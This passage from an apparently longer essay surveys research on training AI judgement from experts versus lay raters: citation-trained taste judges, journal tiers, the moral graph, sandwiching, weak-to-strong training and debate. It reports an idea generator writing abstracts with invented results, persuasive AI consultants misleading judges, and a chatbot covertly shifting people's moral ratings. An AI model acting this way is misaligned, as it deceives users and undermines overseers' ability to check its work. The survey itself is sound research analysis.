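Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried this with citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They took 2.1 million papers from a public preprint archive and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because citation counts differ between fields and grow over time. They kept a pair only if one paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Papers with 20 and 12 citations would qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 would not. This produced 720,341 comparisons, 83% of them in physics.

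They then trained a judge, a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The model writes eight answers for each pair. Each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes answers that score above the average of the eight more likely.

On 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider citation gaps, the best judge, built on a 30-billion-parameter model, rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. A judge was correct only if it picked the right paper in both orders of presentation, so coin tosses would score 25% and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. This rule helps explain some of the largest gains. One small model went from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its initial score means that it had mostly been choosing by position, so part of its gain came from learning to ignore the order.

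The 30B judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, with training raising its score from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training on one field helped less in others. In physics, training only on computer science raised the score from 64.4% to 70.9%, while training on every field raised it to 81.2%. About two fifths of the gain in physics therefore came from something the two fields share.

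### What the models already knew

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the same 1,000 pairs without this training. The trained judge got 11 more pairs right, a difference that chance could probably explain. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science and worse in mathematics and physics.

GPT-5.4 could have done this from memory, since its pretraining text probably included many scientific papers with reference lists, which show which papers were cited. Or it may have learned what researchers tend to find useful and applied that to each abstract. The test on 2025 papers might have helped to separate these explanations, but Tong and colleagues give no GPT-5.4 result for it.

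Their 30B model offers better evidence. Before any citation training, it scored 69.6% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after its release, almost exactly its score on older papers. It couldn't have memorized the new papers' citation counts, so pretraining seems to give a model a good part of the field's sense of what will matter, though some other training after pretraining may also have contributed. Citation training then raised its score on the same pairs to 81.4%.

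### An idea generator and its examiners

Tong and colleagues next used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up papers, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

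Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared ideas from the policy before and after training. They decided by majority vote which paper would have more citations, the same question the judge had answered during training. The larger of two trained policies won 81.5% of these comparisons. No scientist rated the ideas, and nobody carried them out.

Much of that success didn't depend on citations. When the researchers trained the same policy against a version of the judge that had not been trained on the citation data, its win rate was 73.0%. So 23 of the 31.5 points above an even split came from optimising against an ordinary language model's judgments.

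Tong and colleagues offer the three-model panel's 84.4% accuracy on real pairs as a reason to trust it. But a generated abstract, unlike most real ones, can describe work that nobody did. In one of their examples, the trained policy's abstract says that the proposed method recovered more correct answers in mathematics and coding, though nobody had run the experiment. The untrained policy's abstract included similar claims, so the invented results may not explain why the trained policy won. Even so, the panel was judging invented results, and training against an imperfect reward tends to exaggerate whatever the reward can't check.

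A slower test is to wait and see what the field does. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023. Ideas scored well if they closely resembled papers from the next 30 months that had many citations or appeared at leading conferences. Half the ideas came from a system that read related papers first, and these scored 2.5 times as high as the rest. A language model judge rated the two groups almost identically, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

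Among the ideas from the system that read papers first, those the AI judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on the later record, with a correlation of −0.29. The judge may still have been right about novelty, since an original idea is less likely to resemble what other people publish. The correlation of about −0.22 for expected impact is harder to excuse, since expected impact is closer to what the three-model panel was judging. But Jiang used only one AI judge and found no reliable correlation for the other group. The model proposing the ideas was also trained on text up to December 2023, so its training data may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

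### Editors' decisions instead of citations

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations accumulate years after anyone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing, and that they depend on a journal's prestige and an author's connections. They instead use an earlier judgment, the journal's decision to publish the work. In eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch with the research question and theoretical framing but no methods, results or names. They then fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field.

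Random guessing would pick the right tier 25% of the time. The best fine-tuned model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, journal editors and editorial board members judged the same 120 pitches.

| Who placed the management pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading AI models without fine-tuning, on average | 31.1% |
| Editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
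| Majority vote of the editors and board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

These figures don't show that editors are poor judges of research. The correct answer for each pitch was the tier of the journal that had published the article, and that journal's reviewers could read the methods and results. The fine-tuned model was also trained on 4,479 labelled pitches, while each editor rated eight, and only about three editors voted on a typical pitch.

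The models without fine-tuning did much better when they only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier. Three leading ones were right 74% to 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after it. So these models could already get much of the order right, but were bad at placing the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven in the table never put a pitch in the lowest tier. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes the same leniency in AI judges, which avoid calling any research idea "not novel". Leniency does little harm in a comparison, because the judge has to rank one idea below the other. For preference learning, the benefit of the editors' record is therefore closer to GPT-4.1's gain of eight points than to the 28-point gap between the top and bottom of the table.

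Gong and colleagues believe the record contains tacit knowledge that a field holds collectively and no member can fully state. As evidence, they report that a model trained to reason in words before answering reached only 40.3% in management, well below the models trained to name the tier directly. That result fits their explanation, but the citation judge also reasons in words, and it learned well from about 160 times as many examples. Reasoning in words may therefore be a handicap only when examples are scarce.

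### How much individual taste the record leaves out

Citations and acceptances combine the verdicts of many researchers, who may want different things. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, modelled seven researchers in quantum algorithms separately. Their system rates each proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and predicts that a researcher will prefer the first of two proposals if this sum is positive:

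$$U = \sum_k (w_k + \Delta_k)\,x_k + \text{adjustments}$$

Here $x_k$ is the first proposal's lead on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight everyone shares, and $\Delta_k$ is the individual's difference from that weight. The adjustments are rules for particular circumstances. If one proposal leads by a point on novelty and trails by a point on generality, a researcher who gives novelty more weight will choose it, and a colleague who gives generality more weight will choose the other.

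Each researcher made 15 comparisons for the system to learn from and ten more to test it. On a score that counts confident choices more heavily, the shared model alone reached 0.680 and the personal version 0.693, a difference of about one extra correct answer across 70 test comparisons. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same proposals, so their tastes differed, but 15 comparisons were too few to capture much of that difference. Fan and colleagues derived the shared model from a panel of language models that were given the outcome of each piece of research, so it doesn't represent a consensus of physicists either. When they started from the citation judge instead, the personal version scored 0.644.

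Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. On pairs of new ideas, the first researcher's own model predicted their preferences correctly 76.6% of the time, and the second researcher's model did so 74.7% of the time. For the second researcher's preferences, their own model was right 80.0% of the time and the first researcher's model 74.6%. Three reward models trained on AI ratings predicted the two researchers' preferences correctly only 46% to 67% of the time, though they also used different inputs. Each researcher's ratings therefore predicted the other's taste much better than AI ratings did, but with only two people, this could be because they happen to have similar tastes.

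Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a separate policy to propose ideas. To keep persuasive wording from raising the scores, they had another model rewrite every idea in neutral language before scoring, and they took off points for faults such as presenting hoped-for results as findings. The two researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, by then an old model, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Random choices would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared the two policies, so it is unclear whether each policy's ideas suited its own researcher better than the other.

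### Training on the books themselves

A literary practice leaves a different kind of record, the books its members admire. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 prize-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample excerpts from the author being imitated. The raters, who did not know which excerpts were AI-generated, were 28 expert writers from the same programmes, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated lay readers.

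The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. They cut each book into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to produce the excerpt from the description. This training used no preference comparisons. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's excerpt.

| AI model | Experts: closer to the author's style | Experts: better written | Lay readers: closer to the author's style | Lay readers: better written |
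|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The figures in the first row are calculated from published odds ratios, which make the preference look stronger. An odds ratio here divides the odds of choosing the AI by the odds of choosing the human. Experts who chose the AI 27% of the time chose the human nearly three times as often, but the odds ratio is about 0.13, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as an eightfold preference for the human writers.

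The first row shows, with real readers, how pooling can override expert judgement. If a company mixed these readers in the same proportions as the poem example, with 5% experts, about 56% of the votes on quality would go to the prompted AI, which the experts clearly rejected. Experts would have to make up nearly a quarter of the pool to reverse that majority. They also agreed with one another about quality far more than the lay readers did (kappa of 0.41 against 0.08).

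After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's writing. GPT-4o's pretraining data probably included many of these authors, but 20 excerpts in the prompt had not been enough to make it write like them. Fine-tuning on their books was enough, at a median cost of $81 per author, and results were no better for authors with more text to train on. The study didn't include a version of GPT-4o from before its preference training, so we can't tell whether that training had suppressed an ability that fine-tuning restored.

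The two rows also cover different sets of authors, and only the first includes models other than GPT-4o. Some of the change came from removing signs of machine writing. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose the excerpts with the highest detection scores, partly because those had more clichés. Fewer clichés probably do improve the prose, but a model writing a short imitation of an admired author has a standard to copy. A model that can meet that standard might still be unable to tell which new and unfamiliar book deserves admiration.

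### Fashion and visibility

Researchers can cite only papers they know about, and a paper on a crowded topic has more potential citers than an equally good one on a neglected topic. Suppose that one paper's lead over another in citations is the sum of its leads in merit and visibility, and that these two leads are unrelated and vary equally. The paper with more citations will then have more merit in 75% of pairs, or in 65% if visibility varies twice as much as merit. A judge could predict citations perfectly in either case, so an accuracy of 82.7% doesn't show how well it recognises merit.

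The judge's one protection against this problem is that it reads only titles and abstracts. If a paper became popular because its author was famous or a newspaper covered it, and the text gives no sign of this, the extra citations are noise that averages out over 720,341 pairs. The effects of fashionable topics and of skill at making abstracts sound important don't average out, because both show in the text.

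Tong and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. In one test, they compared papers by the same computer scientist from the same three months and subfield. In another, they matched papers closely by topic. Citation training still improved both the 4B and 30B Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points, so an author's reputation or a broad difference of topic can't explain the whole gain. Fashion could still explain part of it, because one method may be more popular than another even within a narrow topic.

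They also tested the 30B judge on other measures. Citation training raised its accuracy at predicting which paper had attracted more online attention, including news coverage and social media, from 78.1% to 86.3%. Its accuracy at predicting peer reviewers' ratings at a machine-learning conference rose from 76.8% to 88.5%. The first result supports the objection, since the judge has evidently learned something about what gets noticed. The second supports the reply that it has learned something about what practitioners value, because reviewers rate a submission before it has had much time to gather citations. But the conference pairs were easy, since each matched a paper that reviewers agreed was among the best with one they agreed was among the worst.

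Pairs on which reviewer ratings and citations conflict would be more informative. A developer could match papers that reviewers rated highly but few people cited with papers that reviewers disliked but many people cited, and see which the judge preferred. It would also help to wait longer before counting citations. The counts for the 2025 papers date from July 2026, when the youngest had been out for about seven months, so they are closer to a measure of early excitement than to Hume's test of whether admiration lasts.

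Gong and colleagues criticise citations for reflecting prestige, but their own journal tiers partly reflect it too, because in seven of the eight social sciences they checked the tiers against citation figures and established lists of journals. They acknowledge that the publication record may favour incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Tastes also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of recent pitches in the correct tier, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer articles, although the first model also had fewer examples to learn from.

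Defenders of practice records can answer that even a fashionable citation is a judgment from inside the practice. Someone who cites a paper on quantum error correction usually works in or near that field and has found some use for the paper, which no lay rater comparing two abstracts could claim. This is a good answer as long as people cite for the field's own reasons. But citations also bring jobs and grants, so they are an external good in MacIntyre's sense, like the candy in his chess story. When researchers write to be cited, or use an AI that proposes whatever will attract citations, they make the record less informative for the next model that learns from it.

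### Pooling practitioners and pooling the public

Replacing the public with practitioners raises the experts' share of the votes in the pooling formula to nearly one. The lay preference that made translation B lose then disappears, however strong it was. Practitioners don't have to agree closely for this to help. The management editors' agreement on exact tiers was barely above chance (kappa = 0.047), yet models could learn from decades of decisions by editors like them.

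Pooling practitioners' preferences preserves the leanings they share, such as a field's fondness for a fashionable method, just as pooling the public's preferences does. It also favours the majority within the field, so a physicist who values generality will lose out if most colleagues value novelty. Still, the small studies of individual taste suggest that colleagues share enough for a common model to be a reasonable starting point.

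This approach depends on what records a field has kept. A few thousand examples were enough for each social science, and poetry magazines must make that many decisions about translations, but they seldom publish the versions they reject. Even the lowest tier of social-science pitches came from articles that some journal had accepted, so the fine-tuned models were never trained on work that every editor refused. A doctor's reply to a worried parent usually leaves no public record of what other doctors thought of it, so for work like this, someone would still have to ask them.

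## Whether non-experts can be helped to recognise expert judgement

A company that has no practice record to learn from and can't afford enough doctors or translators might still get expert-quality judgements from lay raters by helping them. People who can't solve a riddle can often recognise the right answer when they hear it. If lay readers can likewise recognise the merit of translation B once it is explained, an explanation would make their votes better evidence of that merit. But an explanation can also lead people to vote for B when they still don't see its merit.

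### What a critic's remarks can do

In *Critical Communication* (1949), the philosopher Arnold Isenberg discusses a critic who praises El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* for the outline of a group of figures, which rises and falls like a violent wave. Isenberg thinks the critic's remark serves to show viewers where to look. He points out that it can't support the verdict through a general rule, since nobody thinks every painting with a wavelike outline is good. A viewer who follows the remark sees a particular outline in this painting, and only then fully understands what the critic meant.

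Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) explains why a description alone can't settle such a question. Pale colours and thin curves may make one drawing delicate and another insipid, so no list of plain features proves that a drawing is delicate. Critics still get people to see delicacy by pointing to particular lines, naming the quality, trying a metaphor, comparing the drawing with a clumsier one, repeating themselves and gesturing. A translator could do this with a lay reader by reading a line aloud, explaining its two senses and offering a flatter wording for contrast. This is the most promising kind of help for a value that takes discernment to perceive, because a reader who learns to hear the double meaning may hear one in the next poem. But it is slow, and a rater who only reads one note before choosing gets little of it.

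Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle, from the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, is that judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects". He thinks one person can't pass such a judgement on to another, except within very narrow limits. If he is right, a reader who votes for B on a translator's word hasn't judged the poem. The principle is disputed, since people seem to learn from reviews that a film is good. A company that only wants accurate labels may also not care whether its raters formed their opinions first-hand. But a vote that repeats the translator's verdict adds no evidence, so the company might as well use only the translator's vote and save the rater's fee.

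Wollheim thinks people can pass on moral knowledge but not aesthetic judgement. A method could therefore help people endorse one another's moral values and still fail with judgements of poems.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe such a method for moral values. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked how ChatGPT should respond in one of three situations: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

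A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews each participant to find out what they pay attention to when choosing. If a participant offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. Klingefjord and colleagues count the things a participant attends to as values only if attending to them is part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second concern reflects a value. The chatbot writes the result on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists signs of genuine interest and opportunities to guide users towards their passions.

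Participants then compare values by reading stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another. In one, a parent who used to instil discipline now tries to ignite curiosity, having realised that both were ways to give a child a sense of achievement. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by clarifying what mattered about it or by balancing it with other concerns. If most people who read a story say the person became wiser, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one.

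The values are ranked by PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for web pages, which gives a value a high score if arrows reach it from other high-scoring values. In a common version, the score of value $v$ is

$$s(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{s(u)}{n_u}$$

The sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$. Suppose three values each have an arrow to A, and A has an arrow to D. The three score 1 each, A scores 3.55, and D scores highest at 4.02, although only one arrow reaches it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of taking a vote.

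A value that few people would have named can rank first this way, but its rank depends heavily on the last arrow. At three stories each, 500 participants cast at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 for each of the graph's 100 arrows. Eight people who found one story convincing could therefore decide which value ranks first.

### What the trial found

The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, says that disagreement about direction ruled out only two of 71 possible arrows. That is impressive agreement on such divisive topics. But the participants were judging the process, and none had used a model trained on the graph. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

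One published interview suggests that a card can leave out something a participant cares about. The participant began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot produced a card, "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. They eventually accepted the card, but "only with fellow Christians", a limit that the published card does not include.

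In another test, participants were about as likely to choose values written for other situations (38.3%) as values written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that many of the values were worded so generally that they applied equally well to advice about abortion and advice about homework.

Their most important claim for pooled preferences is that experts' values can rise in the ranking without anyone naming the experts in advance. They tested this on the abortion question, where they treated women who had had or considered an abortion as the experts. A language model identified 60 interviews that mentioned this experience, and these contained 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of the interviews, or about 13 people. As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this value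 rose to the top of the PageRank order but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

This is encouraging, but it shows only one value rising in one situation. Most people with the relevant experience had named other values. The participant who called abortion murder had once thought they were pregnant and said they would have had an abortion, so they probably count as an expert too. The graph therefore selected one of several values held by experienced people, and its ranking can't show that the others were less informed.

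It is also unclear whether participants recognised the wisdom of a value or just liked the story. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. The institute's report says that for the method to work with a superintelligent AI, moral reasoning must be "hard to counterfeit", meaning that the AI couldn't make an arbitrary change of values sound wise. A researcher could test this now by having the model write the most convincing story it can for each direction of a change and showing each to a different group. If both groups said the person had become wiser, the arrow between the two values would reflect good storytelling.

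### From the graph to a trained model

The graph ranks values, so someone still has to judge which replies express them. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that annotators or a language model could rate each reply against the winning card. A card for translators might include attention to double meanings that matter in the original. That would help a reader who had never thought to look for double meanings, but not one who can't tell whether a line conveys both meanings naturally.

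In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train a model, have crowd workers evaluate it and publish a paper. The final report on the grant gives no results and says that other funders had covered the work. The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a small model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to the model's page, its training conversations were synthetic, a language model chose which considerations mattered in each, and there is no accompanying paper. The page reports no evaluation. The model therefore can't show whether values endorsed by a large group of people lead to better replies.

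The group's later work is mainly theoretical. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for "thick models of value", which record why people value something and how their values fit together, and gives the moral graph as an example. It objects that a preference ranking doesn't show whether a change of mind is one the person would endorse on reflection or one caused by pressure or manipulation. But it leaves open how to tell whether an AI is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating people, and whether the moral graph can work with larger and more diverse populations.

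### Lay judges with an assistant

Raters could also get help with the judgement itself. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way to test such help, which became known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than lay people but less than experts. Lay people try to get the model to do a task in that subject well, using any help except from experts, and experts then judge the result. For example, parents could use an AI assistant to choose between replies about a child's fever, and paediatricians could then check their choices.

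One commenter on the proposal predicted that lay supervisors would get outputs that only look good. Experts should catch this in a sandwiching experiment, but the prediction is more worrying for outputs that no expert can judge. A company would also have to trust that help which worked in the experiment would keep working when no expert was checking.

In an early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had participants answer multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some of the questions were about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Participants could ask the chatbot for relevant quotations or the best arguments for and against each answer. The researchers warned participants that the chatbot rarely contradicted itself, so an early mistake could shape its later replies, and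 suggested restarting it several times. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, so they evidently benefited from its answers without accepting all of them.

A different approach leaves the lay judge's labels as they are and relies on the model being trained to see past the mistakes in them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large language models on labels from smaller, less accurate ones, which stood in for human supervisors. They measured how much of the accuracy gap the larger model closed:

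$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The student is the larger model after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is its accuracy after training on correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student that starts at 60% could learn from a teacher at 70% and end up at 75% because the two models have different knowledge. If the ceiling were 80%, this student would have recovered half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling.

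Burns and colleagues recovered much of the gap on many language tasks, but only about a tenth in the test closest to preference learning, where they trained reward models on preferences between ChatGPT answers. They hope that a strong model already has the knowledge the task requires and that training only needs to draw it out. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this process mathematically for reward models, using small networks in which the larger one starts with some prior knowledge.

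Like REALM, which also draws on what a model has already learned, this approach should work for an unsafe dose if only some of the labels are wrong. It is riskier for poetry, because a strong model has learned both what readers find easy and what is faithful. Votes that consistently favour the easier version would train it to predict ease rather than faithfulness.

### Debate

An assistant that argues for only one answer may mislead the person it is meant to help. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend when an opponent can expose them. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

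*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and became less accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge choosing between two answers accepts a consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge is right in 70% of cases. If a more persuasive consultant raises the acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, the judge's accuracy falls to 57.5%.

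*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who already held strong beliefs. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs. The models may have done better partly because they already knew more of the answers, so final accuracy alone doesn't show how much they learned from the debate.

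*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this problem by recording what judges believed beforehand. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%, a rise that chance would produce about 3% of the time. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The percentages are consistent with as few as 92 judgements in the debate condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, which is what a company would most want to see for discernment-dependent values. Accuracy on those subtopics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for it.

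*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the judge's verdicts as training rewards, which brings debate closer to preference learning. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's objections. The paper also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate gave weaker overseers their best chance against a system stronger by a fixed margin. The overseers' success fell in all four games as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

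### Whether the gains carry over to values

The questions in these experiments have answers that the researchers can check, so they can tell whether the judges improved. Because the answers are checkable, honest debaters can also rebut a false claim with evidence, such as a quotation from the story or a fact about a vaccine. When the parent compares two replies about a fever, one debater can cite the safe dose, and the other would struggle to dispute it. Debate should therefore work best for fact-dependent values, as long as the judge can check the sources.

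In a debate about the two translations, a dictionary can settle some factual questions, such as whether a word in the original has two senses. It can't settle whether B conveys both senses gracefully, so on that question the debaters would have to act as rival critics. One would point out the double meaning to the reader, and the other would point out the awkward rhythm around it. Hearing both should be fairer than hearing a single critic, but neither debater could prove that the double meaning is worth the awkward rhythm. If the reader notices both features and still prefers A, more debate may not help, because the reader may need some experience of translating to care about the difference.

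| Kind of help | Fact-dependent value | Discernment-dependent value | Practice-dependent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic's guidance | Works, but stating the fact may be enough | Best prospect, given time and examples | May interest someone in the practice, but can't replace taking part |
| The moral graph | Can raise a neglected concern, but doesn't supply missing facts | Tells raters what to attend to without training them to perceive it | Uncertain, because it relies on stories about other people's changes |
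| Debate or an assistant | Works if the judge can check the claims | Helps if the arguments lead the judge to perceive the merit | A judge may follow every argument and still not care |
| Weak-to-strong training | Works if the model knows the fact and the labels don't consistently hide it | Possible if the model has already learned the distinction | May help predict insiders' choices, but lay labels point elsewhere |

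These are expectations, since the experiments didn't sort their questions into the three kinds. The moral graph also faces a problem of principle with practice-dependent values. If participants can understand such a value well enough from a story to see that it is wiser, they didn't need to take part in the practice. If they did need to, their votes must rest on trust in the story or in the people it describes, which may be sensible but isn't the same as recognising the value.

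Sandwiching could test some of these expectations without an answer key. Researchers could first record practised translators' choices, then give lay readers an assistant or a debate and see whether their choices move closer to the translators'. Closer agreement would be useful to a company that wants to predict experts' choices. But it wouldn't show why the readers changed their minds, because an assistant could produce the same agreement by mentioning what translators usually like.

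### Persuasion that looks like recognition

A chatbot can change people's moral judgements without giving them any new insight. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants rated how immoral they found scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with one that stuck to non-moral topics. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale and for strictness when it was below.

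High ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only about half the participants had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, although nobody asked them directly.

The changes in ratings could have another explanation, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot almost always pushed them that way. Ratings in the comparison condition averaged 5.4, near the middle, so upward and downward drifts could have cancelled out there. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out. If they are right, a lasting change of mind after a conversation is poor evidence of insight, because the chatbot could produce one in whichever direction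 it was told to.

The reasons a chatbot gives may not matter much. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument. Every story in the moral graph includes a reason for the change, so an agreement rate alone can't show whether readers found the reason good or just accepted the change the story described.

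For the poem, the false note proposed earlier would roughly measure how many readers switch because they recognise the double meaning. After reading a true note about it, 40 of the 57 readers who had preferred A switched to B. If 30 of 57 similar readers switched after a note describing a double meaning that isn't there, then about ten of the 40 recognised the real one. This assumes that readers who check the poem switch only for the true note, and that everyone else is equally swayed by either. Counting only those ten switches, B would win by 53 votes to 47, with 48 votes from lay readers and five from translators.

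The company wouldn't know which ten readers they were, and couldn't find out by asking everyone again a fortnight later, since persuasion can last that long too. A better test would be the one suggested earlier for translators, in which all 40 readers would look for the double meanings in new translations without notes. Readers who found most of them could judge further poems without help. The company would learn little from the others' votes on this poem beyond what was already in the note.

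## Whose standard should the system follow

Suppose a company has a model that can predict both what experienced translators would admire and what a particular reader would enjoy. A woman who seldom reads poetry asks the model for an English translation of the poem to read on the train home. She would enjoy translation A, which rhymes, but the translators would admire translation B, which keeps the double meaning. The model can write either, so the company has to decide whose standard the model should follow.

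### Why a lay reader might care what experts admire

In "Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem" (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who likes A and isn't one of Hume's true judges should care that those judges, if they exist, prefer B.

Riggle (2015) explains in *On the Aesthetic Ideal* that Levinson thinks a work's aesthetic value lies in its capacity to give ideal critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves. These critics can fully appreciate the works that have stood the test of time, so they know of rewards that someone who lacks their taste has missed. Anyone who wants those rewards has a self-interested reason to develop a taste like theirs. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, an online essay that builds on Levinson, treats a standard of taste as a prediction of which works will give us the most pleasure.

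The prediction is about what she would enjoy after some learning, and learning takes effort. Suppose A gives her 6 units of enjoyment, while B would give her 3 today but 9 once she had learned to read such poems well. If the learning takes 20 units of effort, the extra 3 units of enjoyment per poem outweigh it after seven poems. Someone who plans to read a poem a week has good reason to start. For someone who wants a single poem to read on a train, A is the better choice even if Levinson is right.

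Levinson worries that if all readers followed his advice and perfected their taste, they would have the same preferences and lose what he calls their "aesthetic personality". He replies that ideal critics would still differ in their histories, in how they experience a work, and in which of several equally good works they choose. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, points out that Levinson defines an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so different histories and experiences can't make two personalities different. A choice between equally good works may reflect only a passing mood.

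Riggle is more concerned about people losing their attachments than about everyone's tastes becoming the same. He sees nothing obviously wrong with a world where everyone truly loves the same things, though he objects to one where many people only pretend to. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers Oliver access to all the beauty in the world, but Oliver fears losing his bond with the music he already loves. Loving one thing can also leave a person with less desire for others. The painter Charles Burchfield wrote that he didn't envy Italians their skies, because the countryside around his home was all the beauty he wished for.

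This objection matters more for a poem the woman has loved since childhood than for a translation a model wrote a minute ago. But a model that kept steering her towards poems like B could weaken attachments she already has, without her asking it to.

### Being right and being in charge

Levinson gives the woman a reason to consult the translators, but not the company a reason to overrule her. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more power over policy, he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks being right doesn't give experts authority unless something else connects the two.

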